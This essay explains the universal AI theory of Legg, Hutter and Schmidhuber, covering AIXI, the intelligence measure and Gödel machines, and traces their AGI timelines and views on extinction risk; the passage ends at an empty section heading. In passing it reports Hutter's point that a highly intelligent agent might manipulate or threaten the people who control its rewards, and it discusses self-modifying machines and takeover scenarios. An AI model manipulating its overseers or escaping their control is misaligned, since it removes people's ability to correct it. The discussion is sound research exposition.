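# What Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber have said about existential risk from AI

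## The three researchers and the theory they share

Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber are computer scientists who worked together in the 2000s at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research (IDSIA) in Lugano, Switzerland. They helped build universal AI, a mathematical theory of agents that learn to do well in any environment a computer can simulate. Hutter devised the ideal agent at the center of the theory and named it AIXI. Legg, his doctoral student, worked with him on a numerical definition of intelligence and later cofounded the AI company DeepMind. Schmidhuber, who directed the institute, designed a program that rewrites its own code and is also well known for his work on neural networks.

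All three have written about machines far more intelligent than people and what such machines might do to us. They disagree about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Legg has called AI his number one risk for this century. Hutter has analysed the prospect of superintelligent machines without committing to a forecast. Schmidhuber expects such machines to spread through the cosmos and mostly ignore people, and he welcomes them.

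Their disagreement is puzzling. None of the three can dismiss the risk by saying that superhuman machines are impossible, because they all wrote papers defining what such a machine would be. They also know each other's work in detail. Their disagreement is better explained by something the mathematics leaves out than by the mathematics supporting one of them against the others, and the definitions make that gap easy to find.

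### Careers

Schmidhuber became scientific director of IDSIA in 1995, according to *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a profile from the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. Hutter, who holds a doctorate in physics, writes in *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* that he began his research on universal AI in 2000. He worked on it first at IDSIA and later elsewhere. Both men were still in Lugano in 2003, when Hutter wrote a long introduction to AIXI and Schmidhuber published the first version of his self-rewriting program.

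Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, under Hutter's supervision. The University of Lugano accepted it on 17 June 2008, according to its title page (Legg, 2008), and the university's notice of the defence lists Schmidhuber as co-advisor (USI, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008). Hutter had left Switzerland by then. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which set out their definition of intelligence in December 2007, lists Legg at IDSIA and Hutter at the Australian National University in Canberra.

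After his doctorate, Legg became a postdoctoral researcher at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. According to a talk announcement from that period on the events site The Lecture List, he had won 10,000 dollars from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded to work on AI with reliably good goals. The last item on the talk's programme was "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?" In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, as Hassabis recalled in a post (DeepMind, 2019). Google later merged the company with its Google Brain team to form Google DeepMind.

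Hutter moved to DeepMind in London in 2019 and remains an honorary professor in Canberra. KAUST announced that Schmidhuber would join on 1 October 2021 as director of its AI initiative. He has kept a post in Lugano. DLD's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a speaker page for a June 2026 conference, lists him as scientific director of IDSIA and co-chair of KAUST's centre for generative AI.

### Solomonoff's prior

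Universal AI begins with prediction and the old problem that infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of data. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with an intelligence test question in which the test-taker must continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, because the $k$-th number seems to be $2k$. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. Both rules fit the data, but people choose 10 because $2k$ is simpler, a preference philosophers call Occam's razor.

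Ray Solomonoff, whose work of 1964 founded the theory, turned the preference into a formula. Treat each hypothesis as a program for some fixed general-purpose computer, and measure its simplicity by the length of the program in bits. A program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ then starts with the weight

$$2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Each additional bit halves a program's weight, because a bit has two possible values. A ten-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and a twenty-bit program with about one in a million. Predicting what comes next means discarding every program that conflicts with the observations so far and taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

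The method has a strong guarantee. Suppose that some computable process $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits, and write $K(\mu)$ for the length of the shortest program that describes the process (its Kolmogorov complexity). Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that the next bit is 0, and $\xi_t$ the probability that Solomonoff's method assigns to it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, up to an additive constant,

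$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\big[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu).$$

The sum on the left has infinitely many terms but cannot exceed the finite number on the right, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The bound is about 0.35 units of squared error for each bit of complexity. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the predictor's total squared error is at most about 350 units, however long the sequence runs.

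The length of a description depends somewhat on the choice of computer, since a program that is short in one language may be longer in another. But one computer can always simulate another using a translation program, so switching computers adds at most the length of that translator to any description. Legg and Hutter regard the translator's length as small for any reasonable machine.

### AIXI

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent also acts, and its actions change what it sees next. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, puts Solomonoff's predictor inside a planner. Time passes in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives a perception $x_k$, which consists of an ordinary observation and a number, the reward $r_k$. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible up to some final cycle $m$, and it does not know in advance what kind of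 world it is in. AIXI's rule is to choose

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,\big(r_k+\dots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the Solomonoff weights of every program $q$ that would produce exactly this history of perceptions in response to these actions. This gives the plausibility of one complete possible future, which the formula multiplies by the total reward in that future. The alternating maxima and sums then work backwards from cycle $m$ to the present. The sums average over the world's possible responses, and the maxima are there because the agent will take the best action available at each point. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, and computes everything again.

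Hutter gives arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, where "unbiased" means that the agent has no built-in knowledge of its particular world. But one of his own examples shows that no agent, including AIXI, can approach the best achievable result in every environment. The example has two possible worlds and two actions. In one world, the first action leads to heaven, with maximal reward forever, and the second leads to hell, with no reward. In the other world, the outcomes are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in may choose wrongly on its first move, and no amount of later learning will help. Hutter does prove that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in all environments and strictly better in at least one. He also expects AIXI to be "universally optimal" in a stronger sense, but he labels this only a claim.

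AIXI cannot be run, because a program can approximate the Solomonoff weights but not compute them exactly, and even with the exact weights there would be too many possible futures to evaluate. Hutter therefore designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers every program up to $l$ bits long that needs at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward. AIXI*tl* uses only programs that have a proof, of limited length, that they never overestimate the reward, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. The computation time per cycle is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. Even if programs are limited to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$, so AIXI*tl* is computable in principle but not in practice.

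### Measuring intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure uses the same ingredients to score other agents. They had collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula follows that phrase piece by piece. For an agent $\pi$,

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu} .$$

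Here $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it plays superbly in one fairly complicated environment but fails in nearly all the others, including trivial ones. Even a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

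A toy example with two environments and two agents shows the arithmetic. In both environments, an agent presses one of two buttons, *up* or *down*, and a correct press in cycle $k$ earns a reward of $2^{-k}$, so early successes count most. In the first environment, Constant, the correct press is always *up*. In the second, Alternating (adapted from an example by Legg and Hutter), a press is correct if it differs from the previous one, so the first cycle earns no reward. In this example, Constant takes 3 bits to describe and Alternating takes 5. These figures are invented, since nobody can compute the real ones.

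The first agent, Flipper, presses *up*, *down*, *up*, *down* whatever happens. It earns $\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\dots=\tfrac23$ in Constant and $\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=\tfrac12$ in Alternating. The second agent, Learner, starts with *up*, then repeats a press that was rewarded and switches after one that was not. It earns the full 1 in Constant. In Alternating, only every second press is rewarded, so it earns $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots=\tfrac13$.

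| | Constant (weight 1/8) | Alternating (weight 1/32) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipper | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.099 |
| Learner | 1 | 1/3 | 0.135 |

Learner wins, although Flipper is better in one of the two worlds. If Alternating were the 3-bit environment and Constant the 5-bit one, Flipper would win, with a score of 0.083 to Learner's 0.073. The real measure adds up infinitely many environments, which dilutes the effect of any single one, but the weights clearly affect the result a great deal.

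*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for these particular weights. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence tests already reward using the razor, as the number sequence shows, and that an intelligent choice is one likely to succeed given the evidence, even if it happens to fail. They imagine a questioner who gives you ten dollars each time you answer "yes" but will shoot you if you say it on the thirteenth round. On that round, "yes" is still the intelligent answer, even though a less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

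This seems a fair account of what people mean by intelligence, though it does not show that program length is the right measure of simplicity. The dispute matters less to the question of risk than it might seem, because different weights would change the ranking of agents but not the role of reward in the formula.

No one can compute the measure exactly, either. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical test based on it. They believed that the search for generally intelligent machines needed a reliable way to measure progress. The paper lists Legg's affiliation as DeepMind, which was then about a year old.

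### The Gödel machine

AIXI's decision rule never changes. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), by contrast, Schmidhuber starts with an ordinary computer running an ordinary program and works out when the program should replace itself. The machines are named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself.

The machine starts with an initial program that deals with the world. Any standard learning algorithm will do, and it need not be a good one. Next comes a utility function, which assigns a number to the machine's prospects. Schmidhuber's typical example is the expected sum of rewards from the present time $t$ to the end of the machine's life at $T$,

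$$u = \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\Big],$$

given the current state of the machine and its surroundings. The programmer also supplies axioms, in formal logic, that describe the hardware, the initial software, the utility function and whatever anyone knows about the environment. Finally there is a proof searcher, itself part of the software, which generates candidate replacement programs together with attempted proofs about them.

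The machine carries out a rewrite as soon as the searcher has proved, for a particular replacement program, that

$$u(\text{switch to it now}) \;>\; u(\text{keep the present program and go on searching}).$$

The right-hand side, the value of continuing to search, takes into account every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so a proof of the inequality shows that no later alternative is worth the wait. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite proved to meet this condition globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. He gives the example of an agent that has to avoid hunger. It is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, and it can plan the rest on the way.

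The machine can rewrite almost any part of itself, including the proof searcher. It can spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware if it can prove that the time would be well spent. It can even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better as judged by the old one.

The Gödel machine could in principle be run, although people often group it with AIXI as a device that no one could ever switch on. Schmidhuber defines it for finite hardware, and every step is computable. But it might run for its whole lifetime without improving anything. Its initial searcher tries out proof-writing programs, giving each a share of time that falls exponentially with its length. If these programs draw on ten possible instructions, finding one that is 50 instructions long can take $10^{50}$ times as long as running it. Someone would also have to write down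 correct axioms about the environment, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some useful rewrites will have no proof at all. Without a proof, the machine keeps running its initial program. Schmidhuber prefers it to AIXI*tl* because AIXI*tl* can never escape its enormous slowdowns, which he puts at typically far more than a factor of $10^{1000}$, while a Gödel machine could remove its own if it found the proof. So far, this advantage seems to be only theoretical.

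### The free slot

None of these definitions specifies what goal the agent should have, and the mathematics works the same way whatever the goal is. Most of the later arguments about risk depend on this. AIXI maximises a reward that comes from outside the agent. The intelligence measure averages over every computable way of giving rewards, whether for good deeds, bad deeds or button presses. In a Gödel machine, the programmer writes the utility function, which Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) describes as "arbitrary" and "user-defined".

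Suppose that, in the toy example, every press of *up* in the Constant environment also cut the power to a hospital. No number in the table would change. Learner would still earn its full reward there and still count as more intelligent than Flipper. The power cut would affect their scores only if somebody included it in the reward.

Legg and Hutter considered building a known goal into the agent but decided against it, because each agent would then be limited to one goal. They wanted a definition that could cover a dog, a chess program and a machine nobody had yet imagined, so they let the environment set the goal through the reward signal. This is sensible for a definition of intelligence, but it means that a proof that an agent is supremely intelligent, in their sense, is no evidence of whether it will treat people well.

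The theory doesn't specify a machine's goal, so it doesn't predict that real machines will be hostile or even indifferent to people. If a builder could write human welfare down as a utility function, they could put it into a Gödel machine, and the machine's rule about replacing utility functions would then protect it, just as it would protect a badly written one. A forecast based on the theory, whether hopeful or grim, needs further assumptions about who will choose the goal, what they will choose, and whether the machine will keep it.

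In a 2003 paper, Hutter wrote that the goal of AI systems should be to be useful to humans. In his model, people would eventually be the agent's environment and give it rewards, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He also mentioned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people in charge of the rewards. Schmidhuber has long been interested in artificial curiosity, in which the rewards don't come from people. Instead, the agent earns reward for getting better at predicting or compressing what it observes.

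## When human-level AI would come, and how likely it was to kill us

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who posted on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, started emailing scientists to ask what they thought about the risks from AI. Legg and Schmidhuber answered similar questions from him in the same year, and Legg has been repeating one of his answers ever since.

### Kruel's interviews

*XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints the email Kruel sent to the scientists. He told them that he was neither a journalist nor an academic, called it an informal interview for a community blog, and asked permission to publish. Most of them never answered, as he admitted at the end of *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, and a few answered but asked him to keep their replies private. We therefore can't infer from the series what AI researchers in general believed.

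The questions also varied by person. Kruel asked Legg eight, starting with the years by which he would give human-level machine intelligence a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, assuming no war or disaster got in the way. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. Schmidhuber's interview has five questions, none of them about dates.

On extinction, Kruel asked Schmidhuber for the probability "of us being wiped out by badly done AI". He asked Legg for a conditional probability,

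$$P(\text{negative consequences} \mid \text{badly done AI}),$$

and explained that "negative" meant human extinction, while "extremely negative" meant that humans suffer.

Legg replied that the chance of human extinction depended on the time span. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that dying out within a year of human-level AI was very different from dying out within a million years. He wrote that he didn't know how likely extinction within a year was: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely, since a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of us would do it efficiently.

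This is more uncertain than a simple forecast of high risk, because someone who gives both 5 and 50 per cent is saying that he doesn't know. The question also assumed that somebody would do AI badly. If the chance of that were one in two (a figure invented for illustration), the range for extinction by this route would be 2.5 to 25 per cent.

Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in answer to a different question from Kruel, about which existential risk would do most damage to Legg's long-term goals if nobody did anything about it. He put an engineered pathogen a close second, adding that he knew little about pathogens. This ranking doesn't show how likely he thought the risk was, since even a 5 per cent risk can rank first if the others are lower. So in 2011 Legg thought AI was the worst danger but had no idea how bad it was. He also wanted much more money spent on the problem,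 though he thought the real obstacle was cultural, because few people yet expected human-level AI in their lifetimes.

Schmidhuber's answer on extinction was "Low for the next few months."

Schmidhuber was joking. Kruel hadn't specified a time span, so Schmidhuber chose one short enough to make his answer safe, which left out the period that matters. He can't have meant that the long-run danger was small merely because progress would be slow, since in the same interview he said AI was likely to improve itself rapidly to a superhuman level within the next few decades. Asked how AI compared with other existential risks such as nanotechnology, he guessed that AI risks were "less predictable".

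### The shape of Legg's forecast

Legg had been publishing a forecast on his blog every year. In December 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence) in 2025. When he tried to estimate the date more systematically, 2025 was still the single most likely year, but the mean of his distribution was 2028, and he was 90 per cent confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. On the last day of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, barring something like a nuclear war, and described it as a log-normal distribution.

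A waiting time is log-normal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The distribution rises quickly to a peak and has a long tail on the right. This suits an event that can't happen before today but might take far longer than anyone expects. Its peak, midpoint and average are

$$\text{mode} = e^{\mu-\sigma^2},\qquad \text{median} = e^{\mu},\qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}.$$

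Counted from the end of 2011, Legg's mode was 13 years away and his mean 16. The ratio of mean to mode is $e^{3\sigma^2/2}$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.37. The median is then $16\,e^{-\sigma^2/2}$, or 14.9 years, which is near the end of 2026. Multiplying the median by $e^{1.28\sigma}$ gives 24 years, so his distribution implies a 90 per cent chance of AGI before about 2036. Legg did not publish these two dates, which are calculated from the mode and mean he did publish.

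The same method can be used to check Legg's 2009 post. For a log-normal curve that starts at the end of that year and has his mode and mean, the narrowest range holding 90 per cent of the probability runs from early 2018 to about 2037. This is close to his range of 2018 to 2036. Leaving out 5 per cent at each end instead gives mid-2019 to 2040, which is a poorer match. Legg was probably reporting the narrowest range, and if so his figures are consistent.

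His answers to Kruel imply a different curve. On a log-normal curve the median waiting time is the geometric mean of the 10 and 90 per cent points, so a curve through all three answers has to start at a date $s$ with

$$(2028-s)^2 = (2018-s)(2050-s).$$

The solution is $s \approx 2009.7$, in the autumn of 2009. Its closeness to the blog post of that December may be luck, because three numbers of this kind will always fit some log-normal curve if the later gap is wider than the earlier one. Only the starred figures in the table are Legg's own.

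| | Answers to Kruel, 2011 | Blog, December 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent chance by | 2018* | 2021 |
| Most likely year | 2022 | 2025* |
| 50 per cent chance by | 2028* | end of 2026 |
| Mean | 2032 | 2028* |
| 90 per cent chance by | 2050* | 2036 |
| Chance of arrival after 2050 | 10%* | 0.6% |

The two forecasts are little more than a year apart at the midpoint and 14 years apart at the 90 per cent point. The difference may only reflect Legg's use of round numbers in an email. But it would matter to anyone planning safety research, because one forecast leaves a real chance that human-level AI won't arrive until the second half of the century and the other almost rules that out.

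### Why he expected it in the 2020s

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he first made the prediction while working as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He explained his reasoning that year to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a conversation available as Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*. Kurzweil had persuaded him that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Legg reasoned that algorithms that could use more and more of both would then become very valuable, so people would probably find them. Each improvement in the algorithms would make computing and data more valuable and attract more investment. From these trends he worked out that it should become possible in the 2020s to train a model on far more data than a person experiences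 in a lifetime, and he expected that to be the first step towards AGI.

By 2009 he was at the Gatsby unit and had added an argument from neuroscience. He no longer thought computing power would be the obstacle. The question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms, and the brain offered hints. Experts told him they already had a pretty good idea of how the brain does reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. The cortex was much harder to understand, and he didn't expect neuroscientists to explain it soon. He guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill the cortex's role within ten years.

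Carl Shulman argued in the comments under the post that if people of similar ability and knowledge didn't share Legg's estimate, Legg needed to explain why before he could be 90 per cent sure of an 18-year window. Legg answered that the very few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together had roughly similar estimates, but he conceded that this was quite likely a selection bias. Shulman then named a well-qualified dissenter, Josh Tenenbaum, and Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right."

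The polls collected in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* support Shulman. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave 2020, 2040 and 2075 as the years by which human-level AI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving. In 2011, 35 people at a conference on the impacts of AGI gave 2028, 2050 and 2150. Legg told Kruel there was an even chance by 2028, while the 2011 group put the chance by then at 10 per cent. His date was earlier than both groups' 50 per cent years, even though AI Impacts says several of the groups in its collection probably contain too many people who are especially optimistic about AI arriving soon.

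### The Halloween scenario

On 31 October 2009, five weeks before the blog post, Legg gave a talk on superintelligent machines to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes the last of its 43 slides, which Legg had titled "the Halloween Scenario". It assumed that by the early 2020s

- desktop computers capable of a petaflop, or $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second, would be widely available;
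- researchers would have powerful learning algorithms of the kind then called deep belief networks, which are neural networks with many layers;
- the brain's system of reinforcement learning would be fairly well understood.

Many groups would then be working on brain-like designs for AGI. Some would get promising results, which would get them time on the supercomputers of the day, a thousand times faster than the desktops. The last line of the slide said there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI, meaning no reliable way to give such a machine goals that are good for people. Wood concluded that a nearly human-level program, given a thousand times more computing power, might suddenly become superintelligent, with unpredictable results.

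Legg was describing a bad possibility with substantial odds, not the most likely course of events. A log-normal curve with the mode and mean he published that December gives about a 29 per cent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2023. Most parts of the scenario can now be checked.

The computing assumption, which Wood called a modest extrapolation, proved too optimistic for desktops. Legg wrote in December 2009 that a PC with two high-end graphics cards managed about $10^{13}$ operations per second, so reaching a petaflop ($10^{15}$) required a hundredfold rise. Two of Nvidia's best gaming cards of 2022 could do about $1.65 \times 10^{14}$ at the same numerical precision, a sixth of a petaflop. They passed a petaflop only in the coarse eight-bit arithmetic that neural networks can tolerate. Legg's prediction for supercomputers was closer. He expected one to reach $10^{18}$ operations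 per second by 2020, and the American machine Frontier officially passed that mark in 2022.

Legg did better on learning algorithms, though he was wrong about which ones. Today's language models don't use the techniques he listed in 2009, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis. His slides also featured MC-AIXI, a runnable approximation of Hutter's ideal agent that had learned tic-tac-toe and a simple version of Pac-Man and was moving on to draughts. More than a decade later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter still described its successes as "small toy problems". The more general idea behind AIXI held up. Legg told Patel that large language models are extremely good sequence predictors, and that adding search and a reward signal to a good enough predictor can produce a powerful agent. He thought this was very much in line with his thesis.

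The assumption about the brain is the hardest to judge. Neuroscientists have learned a lot about reward learning since 2009 but still argue about the basics. The assumption turned out not to matter much, because the groups that made the fastest progress weren't copying the brain. Legg compared the models of 2023 with the brain when he described to Patel what they lacked. He said people have a system in the hippocampus for learning particular facts quickly and keeping them, whereas a language model has only its short working memory and the weights it acquires slowly in training.

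The pessimistic assumption about Friendly AI was correct, because nobody had a practical theory of it in the early 2020s. In 2023 Legg told TIME that there was a 70 per cent chance that the problem would be solved by 2028.

The sudden leap from desktop to supercomputer didn't happen, and the way the industry developed made it less likely. In the scenario, someone perfects an algorithm on a cheap machine and then moves it to an enormous one. AI companies have mostly done the opposite, training their most capable models on the largest clusters they can build, with smaller versions reaching ordinary computers later. So people have seen the models trained at each increase in computing power, rather than facing a thousandfold increase all at once. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't supply the missing theory.

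In 2023 Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent and the chance that nobody would have solved the safety problem by then at 30 per cent. If the two were independent, the chance of having AGI by 2028 without a solution would be 15 per cent. Legg didn't calculate this himself, and the two probably aren't independent. He told Patel that a machine can't be consistently ethical without good reasoning and a good model of the world, so research that brings AGI closer may also help with safety. The 15 per cent also isn't a probability of extinction, because AGI might not cause a disaster even if the safety problem were unsolved.

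At the end of 2011, Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. The closest match is probably Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm, but couldn't process sound. It came out in 2022, more than two years later than Legg had predicted.

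### Minimal AGI and full AGI

Legg told Patel that by AGI he meant a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do, and he repeated his 50 per cent chance by 2028. He said he wouldn't be surprised if it took longer, and he expected someone to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. He saw no big obstacles and thought a number of years of research would probably solve the remaining problems. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, a compilation of forecasts, reports that he also gave an 80 per cent chance by 2037 in the year he spoke to Patel. The curves behind his two statements of 2011 imply about 74 and 92 per cent by 2037, so his later estimate lies between them.

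Legg also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, according to the introduction to the Patel transcript. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no date or probability, so Legg could sign it without narrowing his estimate of 5 to 50 per cent. The comparison with pandemics fits his 2011 ranking, in which he placed an engineered pathogen second to AI.

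In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry in December 2025, Legg distinguished between minimal and full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as creating a new scientific theory or a symphony. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond that. Legg thought minimal AGI might be about two years away, with full AGI three to six years later, which would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

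Frontier Voices, an unsigned profile, credits Legg with 16 years of consistency. He has kept the same date, but his forecast has changed a little. Each year without AGI rules out some of the earlier dates he thought possible, so his 50 per cent date should have moved later. If AGI hadn't arrived by December 2025, the chance of its arriving by the end of 2028 would be about 36 per cent on the curve from his 2011 blog, and about 19 per cent on the curve fitted to his answers to Kruel. Legg said 50 per cent, so he had become more confident than his earlier forecasts implied. He had a good reason, since he had seen what large language models could do.

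### Dates from Schmidhuber and Hutter

In The Hindu's interview *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber said he would be "very surprised" if there were no AIs smarter than people within a few decades. The newspaper changed this to "the next two decades" in its summary above the interview, which is firmer than anything he said in it. He expected hardware to become a million times cheaper over 30 years, and a small device to match the brain's computing power soon.

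When human-level AI could arrive depends heavily on how much computing a brain does. Schmidhuber had told Kruel that a few trillion instructions per second was roughly comparable to a human brain. Hutter, writing the following year, cited estimates of $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second, at least a few hundred times more. By Schmidhuber's figure, the PC with two graphics cards that Legg described in 2009 was already powerful enough, and only the software was missing. Nobody knows how to predict when someone will have the necessary ideas, so Schmidhuber's vagueness about the year is reasonable.

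He was less vague about extinction. When The Hindu asked him whether people could go extinct or be exterminated like the Neanderthals, he answered "No." He based this on what the machines would want, not on any estimate of probability. But he added that humans have accidentally wiped out many species, including some we never knew existed, which fits poorly with such a definite answer.

Hutter has been the most reluctant of the three to give a date, but he has given one. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) ends with a list of predictions that he calls speculative. The first is that this century "may" see a technological singularity, by which he means change so fast that it's practically infinite. He gives no probabilities for any of them. Earlier in the paper, he writes that current optimism rests on two beliefs, that a single computer will match the raw power of a human brain in 20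 to 30 years and that software won't be far behind. Based on this passage, AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* describes him as using a prediction of not much later than the 2030s. That reads a bit too much into the passage, since Hutter was explaining why people were optimistic, though he didn't disown the view.

Hutter's introduction contains a better clue. He was responding to an article by the philosopher David Chalmers, and he writes that he shares Chalmers's personal opinions and beliefs on the subject. According to AI Impacts, Chalmers guessed that human-level AI was more likely than not this century. If Hutter meant what he wrote, he put the chance above one half by 2100. In August 2015, on Art Bell's radio show, he estimated that true AI was 20 to 30 years away, according to a summary at the Art Bell Archive. That would be between 2035 and 2045, up to about two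 decades after Legg's date.

Hutter says the danger to human life depends on whether the machines grow inward or outward. If they grow inward, turning a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, people outside can watch from a safe distance without understanding much. If they grow outward, turning more and more matter into computers, people will have to compete with them for resources and will probably have no option but to flee, until the expansion becomes too fast to escape. Hutter writes that growth in 2012 was going in both directions and that external constraints would decide the balance. Unlike Legg, he gives no numbers for the danger, and a reader would have to estimate the probability of outward growth to get a probability of extinction from his account.

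Hutter gives no date or probability in his more recent talks either. In a 2024 lecture, transcribed in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he warns that a small error in safety research can cause a catastrophic failure, and then discusses what superintelligent agents would do and how to design safer ones. The abstract that AIML (2025), a machine learning institute in Adelaide, published for his November talk there is about definitions, proofs and approximations of AIXI.

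### Who else expects it, and what would count

Expert opinion has moved closer to Legg's forecast but has not reached it. In the expert surveys collected by AI Impacts, the forecast year for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 1,714 respondents. They were forecasting machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much more demanding standard than minimal AGI. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, had thought him "pretty crazy". In 2023 both came round to expecting human-level AI within 5 to 20 years.

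The leaders of AI companies now talk about dates as near as his, or nearer. At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic kept to his prediction that systems at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields could emerge in 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, gave a 50 per cent chance of AI with human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He thought AI was advancing fast in coding and mathematics, but that progress in the natural sciences would be harder. But Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on existential risk, told Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

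Ord doesn't think that the systems of mid-2026 already qualify. He and Amodei may disagree less than their dates suggest, because they may be talking about different kinds of system. A system could do prize-winning mathematics and still fail at a task that any office worker can do. It would be well on the way to meeting Amodei's standard, but it wouldn't be minimal AGI by Legg's definition, which requires ordinary competence with no gaps.

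Legg proposes to settle such cases with a test in two stages. A system first has to pass a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for something that people can usually do and the machine can't. If they find nothing, he would call it AGI. This test is much harder to game than a fixed benchmark, since nobody can train a machine in advance on the tasks the teams will think of. A system that reliably fails even one ordinary task doesn't pass, however high its scores on other tests. The weak point is deciding what is typical. People's abilities vary a good deal, and a team that searches for months may find a task that the machine fails but so do a third of adults, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the AGI Legg forecast had arrived.

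## Whether intelligence can explode

Once machines reach human-level intelligence, they might stay near that level for decades, which would give people time to learn to control them, or they might far surpass us within a year. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Hutter wrote a paper about whether the idea of an intelligence explosion is even clear. Schmidhuber and Legg answered much more briefly when Kruel asked them, and the three men disagreed.

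### Solomonoff's infinity point

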